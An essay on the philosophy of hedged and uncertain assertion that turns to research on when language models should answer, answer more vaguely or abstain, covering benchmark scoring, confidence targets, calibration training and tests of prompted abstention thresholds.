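Researchers who read specialist journals know that many new results will turn out to be wrong. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists may properly announce conclusions to fellow researchers in articles, preprints and talks even if those conclusions fail every usual norm of assertion. They leave open whether such announcements count as assertions.

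In Dang and Bright's main example, a scientist called Zahra spends months testing a new hypothesis with the best methods in her field. She knows that the existing research as a whole doesn't support it, and she doesn't fully believe it. She still argues for it in a leading journal, and later work shows it is false. Dang and Bright think she behaved exactly as a scientist should.

Dang and Bright also describe the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral pairs of particles. The leading theory was that they were pulses in the aether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Bragg knew of experiments by Charles Barkla that supported the pulse theory, and in 1912 an experiment with crystals refuted Bragg's theory. But Bragg's articles led other physicists to study X-rays, and both men later won Nobel Prizes. They had disagreed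 partly because Bragg worked with higher-energy X-rays, which behave more like particles. According to Dang and Bright, without the conflict between the two men's results, physicists would not have found out that the energy of the rays depends on how you produce them.

A norm requiring truth would therefore forbid many of the papers that help a field correct itself. A norm of justified belief would forbid them too, because a scientist's total evidence includes how often findings like hers have failed. She could perhaps still believe her result if she ignored that record, but Dang and Bright think a good social system can't require people to be ignorant or irrational.

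The argument is also a problem for Mandelkern and Dorst's weaker norm. If four researchers shared your evidence about Latif and could argue only for the school they thought he would choose, all four would argue for Yale, and nobody would look for evidence for Harvard, which has a 30% chance of being right. If Zahra thinks a rival hypothesis is more likely than her own, she isn't saying the strongest thing she believes about the subject. Bragg is a poorer example, because he wrote privately in 1910 that his theory seemed the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". On Holguín's account, that is enough for belief.

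Dang and Bright tentatively propose a different norm. You may advance a conclusion if you would be justified in believing it with no evidence except your own properly conducted study and the earlier work that your field expects you to take into account. Zahra can meet this condition even though the rest of what she knows counts against her hypothesis.

An obvious objection is that the scientist could instead write that her data support the hypothesis, which is true and which she believes. Bragg himself often qualified his claims with phrases like "almost surely". Dang and Bright agree that scientists could write this way, but say that their concern is which claims deserve further study, whatever the wording. Although this reply protects their point about research, it weakens their point about assertion, because if a careful rewording would encourage the same experiments, collective inquiry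 doesn't require anyone to state flatly what she doesn't believe.

In a post on the blog Sandwalk, *Philosophers argue that scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed* (2021), a scientist complained that these philosophers' view abandons standards scientists had considered essential. But the philosophers require proper methods and make no allowance for fraud. The complaint would be decisive if they excused false reports of data as well as false conclusions. The difference matters because other researchers can test Zahra's hypothesis for themselves but have to rely on her measurements.

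Dang and Bright apply stricter norms when scientists advise governments or the public than when they write for other scientists, and warn that confusing the two audiences could be disastrous. But the audiences overlap, because journalists and patients also read journal articles. Someone who finds Zahra's abstract online will see that she advocates the hypothesis, but may have no way to tell that she doubts it.

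## What does a hedge change?

If Zahra had written "I suspect" before her conclusion, a patient who found the abstract online would have known not to rely on it. Hedging is one of several ways to answer a question when you don't know the answer, and the way you choose affects how listeners can use what you say.

### Five answers for the landlord

Suppose your credence that Latif will come to Yale is 0.38. His landlord in New Haven asks you where Latif will go, because the landlord is deciding whether to hold an apartment for him. Holding it gains the landlord $600 if Latif comes and costs him $400 if Latif doesn't. By the arithmetic that gave W/(R + W), the landlord should hold it only if his own credence that Latif will come is above 400/1,000, or 0.40.

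| Your answer | What the landlord gains | What he loses |
|---|---|---|
| "He's going to Yale." | A complete answer, and someone to blame if it is false | Any warning of the 62% chance of error |
| "He's going to Yale or Harvard." | A safer claim that excludes two schools | Which of the two you favor, and any warning of the 32% chance of error |
| "I think he's going to Yale." | Your favorite, and a warning that you don't know | How strongly you favor it |
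| "There's a 38% chance that he'll go to Yale." | The number he needs for his decision | Whether Yale is the favorite |
| "I don't know." | A reason to ask somebody else | Everything you could have told him |

If he believes the flat answer, he will hold the apartment, at an expected loss of $20 by your credences. "I think he's going to Yale" keeps him from mistaking a guess for news, but he still can't tell whether to hold the apartment. The favorite among four schools must have a probability of at least 25%, so he knows only that your credence in Yale is between 25% and 100%.

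The landlord can make his decision using the number, but a friend who is just curious might prefer the hedge. From "38%" alone, she can't tell whether Yale is the most likely school, because Harvard could have the other 62%. Declining to answer does the landlord little harm if he can ask Latif himself, but more if you are his only source. You can also combine the options by saying, "I don't know, but I think Yale, since 38% of earlier applicants with the same offers went there." This is longer, but it gives him your best guess, your confidence and your evidence.

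### Commitment, opinion or probability?

Philosophers usually distinguish the content of an assertion, which is what the speaker presents as true, from its force, which is how she commits herself to it. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) hold that a hedge weakens the speaker's commitment. They show that the same word can affect either force or content. If someone asks who left the party and you answer "Jane probably left", a listener can object, "That's false. Only Jack left." The objection is about who left, so your answer was too, and "probably" only weakened your commitment to it. But if the question was "Who probably left the party?", then "probably" is part of the content of your answer and not a hedge, and the listener would object that Jane's leaving is improbable.

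Benton and van Elswyk explain the weaker commitment by how a speaker represents herself. If you say flatly that Jane left, you represent yourself as knowing it and are responsible for having that knowledge. If you say "Jane, I guess, left the party", you represent yourself as guessing and are responsible only for having what a guess requires. This fits the knowledge norm well, but only if the hedged sentence isn't an assertion. If it were, you would be breaking the norm by openly guessing, even though you have done nothing wrong. Defenders of the norm can call the hedged sentence a different speech act, such as a guess or a conjecture. Benton and van Elswyk concede that these defenders might then need as many speech acts as there are epistemic positions weaker than knowledge.

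On another account, "I think" changes the content, so that you are talking about your own mind. This is right when someone asks, "Where do you think Latif will go?" It works less well when the question is where he will go. A report of your opinion would be true even if he had chosen Harvard, but a friend who knew this would still correct you. Yet "I think" does tell people what you think. In an example from van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle's *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, Anna says, "The talk was about population ethics, I believe," and a listener can later report that Anna believes this. It seems best to say that a speaker like Anna both offers an answer about the talk and, by mentioning her belief, shows how strongly she is committed to that answer.

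Moss (2018) proposes a larger change to the theory of content. She argues that a credence can be knowledge, so your 0.4 credence that it is raining could be something you know. She replaces ordinary contents with sets of probability spaces, as Easwaran (2018) explains in *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of her book. A probability space is a set of possibilities together with a probability for each. The content of "Latif is more likely to choose Yale than NYU" is the set of spaces that give Yale a higher probability than NYU. You believe this content if your credences form one of those spaces. As MacFarlane (2019) stresses in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, you don't also need an opinion about objective chances, frequencies or anyone's evidence.

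On this view, someone who asserts "it's probably raining" is fully committed to a probabilistic content and may know that content. This gives knowledge a role in decisions where people lack ordinary knowledge. In Easwaran's example, you don't know that a restaurant is to the left, but you do know that it is probably to the left, and that knowledge is enough to make walking to the right irrational.

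Probabilistic knowledge also requires more than a reasonable credence. Suppose 60% of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying, and Elwood is in the crowd. A credence of 0.6 that he climbed it is justified, but Moss denies that you know there is a 60% chance he did, because you can't rule out that he is an exception. Your 38% credence that Latif will choose Yale also comes from a statistic about other people. As Easwaran describes the theory, a moral or legal norm can require us to consider that a person may differ from the group before we judge him. No such norm obviously applies to a guess about law school, so Moss can perhaps allow that you know there is a 38% chance Latif will choose Yale.

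People can know only what is true, and this creates a difficulty. Suppose Latif has already chosen Harvard and will tell you tomorrow. You will then know that he is certain to go to Harvard, and therefore not 38% likely to go to Yale. But if you know today that he is 38% likely to go to Yale, that is true, and what you believe tomorrow must be false. MacFarlane makes this objection with a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. He proposes that the truth of a probabilistic claim depends on the information of the person assessing it, so each belief can be true relative to the information you have when you hold it. Moss rejects relative truth, and it is hard to see how she can count both beliefs as knowledge without it.

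All three accounts can explain why "I think it's raining, but I don't know" sounds fine but "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd. If hedges weaken commitment, "I think" removes the claim to knowledge that "I don't know" would contradict. If "I think" describes your state of mind, you can know your opinion without knowing whether it's raining. Moss's account applies most directly to "It's probably raining, but I don't know that it is," where you may know the probabilistic content without knowing that it is raining.

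Other sentences distinguish the accounts better. "It's probably raining, but I don't know that it's probably raining" sounds bad, as it should if the speaker asserted a probabilistic content and assertion requires knowledge. On the other side, van Elswyk points out in *Hedged testimony* that when someone has answered a question with "probably", "How do you know that?" is out of place, and it is more natural to ask why she thinks it probable. If she had claimed to know a probability, "How do you know that?" should be acceptable, although Moss could reply that "that" refers to the rain, not its probability.

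### "I believe" and the norm of belief

Some philosophers who accept the knowledge norm of assertion think you should also believe only what you know. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle argue that if this were so, nobody could hedge with "I believe". Someone who says flatly that the talk was about population ethics commits herself to knowing it. If she adds "I believe", she commits herself to believing it. But if belief required knowledge, she would still be committed to knowing it, so her answer would be no weaker.

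They support this with a comparison. "The talk was about population ethics, I know" is an awkward answer to a question about the talk, because the first half already commits the speaker to knowing. Adding "I believe" instead sounds natural and weakens the answer, whereas it should be just as awkward if belief required knowledge. The argument requires only that people can hedge with "I believe", even though it is an uncommon hedge. In a corpus of spoken American English, Hedberg and Elouazizi found that it made up 2.1% of such phrases, compared with 68% for "I think" and 28.6% for "I guess".

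Defenders of the knowledge norm of belief have replied that "believe" is ambiguous, and that in a hedge it means only high confidence. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle answer that the listener who reports what Anna believes doesn't seem to use the word in a different sense. Verbs, adverbs and adjectives can all hedge in many languages, and it would be strange if each had a second meaning for hedging.

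Their argument also counts against some weaker norms of assertion. If assertion required only reasonable belief, "The talk was about population ethics, I reasonably believe" should be as strong as the plain sentence, but it is weaker. Mandelkern and Dorst's weak norm faces a similar problem, though they can reply, as in the case of the bank customer, that "I think" lets the listener infer that you don't know.

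Lauffer, in *A Defense of Knowledge Norm Parity*, accepts that "believe" has a single meaning and still defends knowledge as the norm of both belief and assertion. He treats knowledge as coming in specific kinds, as blue comes in shades. To believe something properly, you need only know it in some way, but to assert it, you may need to know it in the way the situation demands. For example, a doctor who hasn't looked at a patient's chart hears from her assistant that the patient has pancreatic cancer. She may know that he has cancer, but she isn't in a position to tell him so, because he is entitled to expect her to have examined the evidence herself. On Lauffer's view, a speaker who says "I believe" signals that she lacks the kind of knowledge the situation demands, not that she lacks knowledge altogether.

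This shows how belief and assertion could share a norm and still have different standards. It fits the doctor well but guesses much less well. Lauffer discusses a three-horse race like Dorst's, where it seems fine to say "I believe horse A will win" although A's chance is only 45%. He doesn't rule out that someone could know something that is probably false, but he prefers to say that the belief breaks a norm and only looks proper. He suggests that people compare A with each rival separately and forget that the rivals together are more likely to win. That may explain why a hasty bettor would say this. But you can add up the figures for Latif, see that he has a 62% chance of going somewhere other than Yale, and still find it natural to say that you think he'll go to Yale.

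### How likely is "likely"?

A speaker who wants to be more exact than "I think" can say "possibly" or "likely", but listeners may infer a different probability from the one she intended. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence officer Sherman Kent described a 1951 report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

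Some institutions have since assigned numerical ranges to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses "likely" for probabilities of 66–100%, while the US intelligence agencies use it for 55–80%. The table applies each organization's seven standard terms to Latif.

| Claim | Probability | IPCC term | US intelligence term |
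|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | about as likely as not (33–66%) | unlikely (20–45%) |
| Not Yale | 0.62 | about as likely as not (33–66%) | likely (55–80%) |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | likely (66–100%) | likely (55–80%) |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | likely (66–100%) | very likely (80–95%) |

Official definitions help only readers who know and use them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probabilities the writers had in mind. On average, the estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, so they were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the researchers printed the numerical range next to each term, the estimates matched the definitions better and varied less between readers.

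Where the range appears also matters. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Without any guide, people's readings matched the scale 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets beside the word, they matched it 66% of the time. Putting the definitions in a separate window, or in a box that opened when readers moved the mouse over the word, didn't help much. These results are a good reason to print the range in the sentence. But a range can still be too wide for the decision. If you told the landlord that Yale was "unlikely (20–45%)", he still wouldn't know whether the probability was above the 0.40 he needs.

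### "Probably Yale" at 38%

Neither organization would call a 38% chance "likely". Van Elswyk, using Moss's theory, similarly holds that a speaker who says "probably" is telling the listener to have a credence above 0.5. Yet if a friend asks where Latif will go, "Yale, probably" is a natural answer.

The reason seems to be that the question leads the listener to compare Yale with Harvard, Stanford and NYU one at a time, and Yale is more likely than any of them. If your friend asks instead whether Latif will go to Yale, "probably" sounds wrong and "probably not" sounds right. In the first conversation, you offer Yale as your best guess and add "probably" to show that it is only a guess, not to say that Yale is more likely than all the other schools together.

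Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells found a related pattern in *The alternative-outcomes effect* (1998). Participants imagined holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle. They felt more confident of winning when five rivals held between 12 and 15 tickets each than when one rival held 52, although their chance was 24% either way. So how likely an outcome seems depends partly on its strongest competitor. Lauffer would call this a mistake, and it is one if the participants are deciding how much to pay for their tickets. It is less clearly a mistake in a conversation about which outcome to expect.

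The landlord, however, has only one school to consider. If you tell him "probably Yale", he may reasonably take you to mean that the chance is above one half, and hold the apartment. "Most likely Yale" is safer because it makes the comparison with other schools explicit, though he would still have to ask how likely Yale is.

### Hedging everything

Hedging every claim might seem prudent if hedges protect listeners from relying on guesses. People already hedge often. Van Elswyk cites a 1982 study by Prince and colleagues, who recorded a hedge about every fifteen seconds in conversations between physicians.

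Van Elswyk argues that hedging persists because it alerts listeners to the risk that a claim is false. It also protects the speaker's reputation and reduces her responsibility, but those benefits alone would give listeners no reason to accept hedged claims. He proposes the norm that a speaker must be in the epistemic position she signals. If she says "I know", she must know, and if she says "probably", the claim must be probable for her. The norm forbids her to present a guess as knowledge, but it lets her say "I think" when she knows, because anyone who knows something also thinks it.

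That freedom disadvantages the listener, because on van Elswyk's account a speaker's word ordinarily entitles him only to an attitude no stronger than the one she signals. Suppose a friend knows that Latif has turned down NYU, but tells his aunt only, "I think he's turned it down." The aunt needs a credence above about 0.91 before she should rent out her spare room in New York. If the hedge raises her credence only from 0.88 to 0.90, she will keep the room empty and lose $1,000 in rent, although the friend could have told her that he had definitely turned it down. The friend may have hedged only to be polite, or to avoid an argument if the aunt challenged her, but she has also misled the aunt, since "I think" suggests that she doesn't know.

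Hedging also limits whom listeners can hold to account. If you say that Latif might go to Yale and he goes to Harvard, nobody can show that you were wrong, because you said only that Yale was possible. If your friend hears you and tells the landlord flatly that Latif is going to Yale, she can't refer him to you when he asks how she knows, because she dropped the hedge and took on a responsibility that you never accepted. This is reasonable if you were unsure, but if you knew and hedged anyway, you have kept your evidence from the landlord and left nobody who can properly answer him.

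Van Elswyk notes that some speakers hedge because listeners would punish them unfairly for sounding sure, so hedging too much isn't always an attempt to avoid blame. These speakers are harmed too, since prejudice keeps them from speaking as people who know.

Constant hedging also makes each hedge less informative. Suppose a colleague knows half of what she tells you, and always hedges when she doesn't know. If she also hedges 10% of the things she does know, there is only a 9% chance that she knows something she hedges. If she hedges 90% of the things she knows, that chance is 47%, close to the 50% you would have assumed before she spoke. Van Elswyk allows that a listener familiar with such a speaker can learn to treat her "probably" as a sign of knowledge. But a stranger can't make that correction, and a listener who has learned to make it will miss the warning when she is really in doubt.

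## When should a language model answer, answer less specifically, or decline?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a vast amount of it. When it can't answer a question reliably, it can answer flatly, give a vaguer answer, add a hedge or decline, much as you could with Latif's landlord. Models often answer flatly and get it wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

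### Why models guess

Developers first train a model to imitate a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with sorting them into valid ones and errors. You can use any model for sorting by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model produces errors at least about twice as often as it sorts statements wrongly. For facts without a pattern, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. So if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

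Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because of how developers grade benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability c of being correct therefore has an expected score of c, while declining scores 0. Even "NYU" would earn 0.12 points on average as an answer about Latif. A model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure.

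Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know" and deduct nothing for a wrong answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing falsehoods. Specialized hallucination tests do penalize errors, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests can outweigh the rest. Some exams for people also subtract points for mistakes, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

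This shows which behavior the grading rewards, but not how much of a model's guessing the grading causes. It would be better evidence if models guessed less when developers changed the scoring.

### A stated target

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability c is then

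c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when c is above t, which matches the threshold W/(R + W). When t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Kalai and colleagues print 2, which must be a slip, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, also corrects it to 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would have a positive expected score whenever c is above 2/3, so a model that was 70% confident would score better on average by ignoring the instruction.

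Moon tests a 2026 version of the proposal that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. These scores are the original ones multiplied by 1 − t, plus t, so the best choice is always the same under both versions. The newer version is easier to explain, since you should decline whenever t points for certain are worth more than a c chance of 1 point.

Earlier tests with penalties usually didn't tell the model what the penalty was. A model that often declines does best if the hidden penalty is high, and one that usually answers does best if it is low, so the ranking depends on a number the developers had to guess. If the instructions state the confidence target, a single model can do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error causes, but that harm differs from user to user. Latif's aunt needs a credence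 above about 0.91 before she rents out her spare room, while someone who is just curious may be happy with a guess. Kalai and colleagues think even an arbitrary target is fair as long as the instructions state it, and they want existing benchmarks to adopt targets so that developers can't ignore them.

### From many targets to honest confidence

A developer can ask the model to give its confidence, p, along with its answer, instead of giving it a target. She can then score the response at every possible target t, counting the model as answering when t is below p and abstaining when t is above p. If she adds up the scores over all targets, the model does best by giving its true probability of being correct.

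To see why, first multiply the scores by 1 − t. A correct answer now earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining still earns 0. This doesn't change when answering pays, but it keeps the penalty below 1. Without it, a model that claimed to be certain and was wrong would lose an infinite amount. Now integrate over the targets from 0 to p, where the model counts as answering:

correct answer: ∫₀ᵖ (1 − t) dt = p − p²/2

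wrong answer: ∫₀ᵖ (−t) dt = −p²/2

If the answer has a probability c of being correct, the expected total is

c(p − p²/2) − (1 − c)p²/2 = cp − p²/2 = c²/2 − (p − c)²/2.

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals c. Suppose a model answers "Yale" about Latif. If it states a confidence of 0.38, its expected total is 0.072. If it states 0.9, the total is −0.063, worse than the 0 it would get by stating no confidence at all.

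The total is closely related to the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. Let v be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared error (p − v)², so lower is better, and the total equals half of v − (p − v)². Once the model has chosen its answer, v doesn't depend on the confidence it states, so maximizing the expected total means minimizing the expected Brier score. The separate v term is needed in training because it rewards the model for choosing a correct answer. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0.

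This calculation weights every target equally. If a developer gives extra weight to targets near 0 and 1, she gets a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. A model still gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence.

### Training models to abstain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried both methods. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In preliminary experiments, they stated a random target t with each math problem and penalized wrong answers by t/(1 − t). The model learned to abstain, but it did so about equally often at every target. It declined too many problems even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

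They had more success when the model stated its confidence and a separate rule compared that number with the target. They trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, using the score derived above, doubled. On problems from a 2024 American math competition, the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 22 when they trained the same model only to be correct. The model trained with the score also solved 76% of the problems, compared with 71% for the other.

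On 100 harder problems, the trained model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time. GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, did so 71% of the time, although it solved 68% of the problems and the trained model only 40%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration separately from knowledge. Their test on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, supports this only in part. After training only on math, the model's confidence on these questions was off by 46 points, down from 82, but it was still far too confident and got only 6% of the answers right.

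*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on stated targets had failed. The usual algorithm has the model respond to each question several times. It subtracts the average score from each response's score, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. The scores are 1 and −1 if the target is 0.5, and 1 and −9 if it is 0.9. After the two adjustments they are 1 and −1 in both cases, so the higher penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted scores only when the responses to a question include a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, which rarely happened.

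He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. That restored the difference between targets, but the very large penalties at high targets could make training unstable, so they gradually rescaled the scores during training to the version multiplied by 1 − t. When they raised the target from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, though its average accuracy stayed below the highest one.

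The results of a larger, 30-billion-parameter model varied a lot between subjects. The table shows how often it was right when it had to answer, how far its accuracy fell below the target on average, and its average rescaled score. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Benchmark | Correct when forced to answer | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 95% | 0 points | 0.504 |
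| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 27% | 0 points | 0.091 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 47% | 7 points | 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts from many fields) | 20% | 21 points | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8% | 37 points | −0.132 |

The model did well on competition math even though it could solve only a quarter of the problems, because it could predict which ones it was likely to get wrong. On obscure facts, it would have scored better by never answering, and it fell short by almost as much as a model trained only to be correct. So this training works best where the model has some way to detect its own mistakes, and a user who asks for 90% reliability on an obscure fact won't get it.

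Small risks of error add up over the steps of a long solution, as they do in the historian's book, but declining to give the solution would throw away a lot of correct work. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models to state a confidence for every step, so that users can see which steps are doubtful. They could check only the final answer during training, so they combined the confidences into one number. Multiplying them assumes that errors are independent, but a wrong solution often contains several errors. Using the lowest confidence instead separated right steps from wrong ones better (79%, against 74% with multiplication and 62% before training).

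### Do models follow a target in the prompt?

Most people use models without training of this kind, and can only state the target in their question. That could work if models already decline when their confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether they do, using 1,000 four-choice factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions.

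When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to answer, it was right 63.7% of the time. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Abstaining on more than half the questions therefore raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. This threshold may depend on the prompt, which said that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be "safe than sorry".

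To test whether low confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions it was more and less confident about, then added or subtracted that difference while it responded to new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they shifted it most towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they shifted it most towards high confidence. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model acted on it. However, they chose the confident questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to answer as well as confidence.

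The researchers also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. If a model follows this instruction, a one-point rise in confidence should offset a one-point rise in the threshold. It offset 1.8 points for GPT-4o and only 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o also had a strong tendency to abstain. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only 46%. Gemma at first almost never abstained at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. The models did use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but they didn't apply the stated threshold as a user would expect.

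Moon's tests suggest that many smaller models respond to the prompt's wording and hardly at all to the numerical target. He asked 12 versions of four open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) the same 500 questions at different targets. In half the tests, he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often they abstained on average.

| Prompt | No target | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
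|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, whereas a higher target slightly reduced abstention in both rows. The 91% in the second row therefore does not show that the models were carefully following a target of 0.75. When the line was missing, one version was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, for example by declining a question at a lower target and answering it at a higher one, which no fixed set of credences could justify.

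Moon also told the models how likely their own answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that number with the target. They still barely responded to the target. This suggests that they have trouble applying the rule, not just estimating confidence, although two of the four model families partly relied on their own estimate instead of the one he supplied. The largest models Moon tested had 32 billion parameters, so more capable ones may do better. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

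An alternative is to ask the model whether its answer is true, convert its response to a probability using questions with known answers, and compare that probability with the target outside the model. At a target of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy this way, compared with 7% of the questions with 82% accuracy when given the "I abstain" line. But when Moon converted the probabilities using one set of questions and applied them to another, the method sometimes did worse than always abstaining. Training one model on examples of when to answer didn't reliably help either. At a target of 0.75, the trained model answered 1% of the questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%. It would be useful to know whether He and colleagues' models pass the same test.

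Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside models to find out why they answer when they shouldn't. They used questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. Before a model produces its first word, it scores every possible first word. They subtracted the best score of a word that begins an abstention from the best score of any other word. A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. Across ten models, the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, though it was usually lower for these than for answerable ones.

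Nguyen and colleagues found that a small share of a model's components, typically about 5%, had the most influence on whether it answered or abstained. Models process text in a series of layers, and components in earlier layers tended to push towards answering, while those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. A small program that used the activity of these components improved this choice by 12.2 percentage points, so the models had information that they weren't using well. But detecting that a question has no answer is different from being 70% sure of an answer, so this finding doesn't explain why models ignore the number in a target.

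### What a threshold leaves out

So far the model could only give one answer or none. Suppose a user asks when a painter was born. The model has a 30% chance of being right if it gives the exact day, 55% if it gives only the month and year, and 90% if it gives only the year. Most benchmarks would mark the year as wrong or incomplete, so the model would have to guess the day or abstain, even though a less specific answer would be useful.

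Accepting vaguer answers as correct creates the opposite problem. For a given target t, the score (c − t)/(1 − t) depends only on c, so the year scores more than the month, and the month more than the day. "Some time in the last thousand years" would score highest, like "one of the four" in Latif's case. For the model to choose sensibly between the day, the month and the year, the score must also reward specificity.

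Kalai and colleagues say a model should give the most useful response in which it has at least a target level of confidence. If it is 55% confident of the month and 90% confident of the year, it should give the month when the target is 0.5 and the year when the target is 0.75. The rule is sensible, but their scores don't reward following it because they don't measure usefulness. The rule also allows no trade-off between confidence and usefulness once a response meets the target. With a target of 0.5, the model must choose the month over the year, however little the user cares about the month.

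Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, propose a score that does include informativeness. Granularity is how fine or coarse an answer is. They start with a window of 1,000 years and measure how much an answer narrows it:

informativeness = log(1,000 ÷ years left open) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ length of one day in years).

An answer's informativeness is 1 if it names an exact day and 0 if it covers the whole window. A correct answer scores its informativeness, a wrong answer scores -1 however vague it is, and abstaining scores 0. The table compares this scoring rule with Kalai and colleagues' score at a target of 0.5.

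| Answer | Probability | Expected score, t = 0.5 | Informativeness | Expected score with informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 0.30 | −0.40 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| Month and year | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Some time in the 1,000 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The year is now the best answer. The month would be better if its probability rose above about 0.80. The logarithm matters because if we measured informativeness by the share of days excluded, as Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for guesses would, the year would already score 0.999 and there would be almost no reason to name the day.

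The scale still involves choices. With a window of 100 years instead of 1,000, a correct year would score less than half a point. More importantly, the year isn't always the most useful part of a date. Someone who wants to send the painter a birthday card needs the day and the month, not the year. As with the relative who asked about the coast, the score has to depend on the user's question.

### Training models to give coarser answers

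The idea of adjusting how specific an answer is predates these training methods. Ellinger and Groh recount that in 2024 Gal Yona and colleagues collected questions with correct answers at several levels of specificity. The question of who wrote *The Golden Gate*, for example, could be answered with "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" or "a novelist". Yona's group also proposed sampling several responses from a model and returning the most specific answer consistent with them. If the responses had nothing useful in common, the method abstained. Other researchers have since applied the approach to longer texts by replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones.

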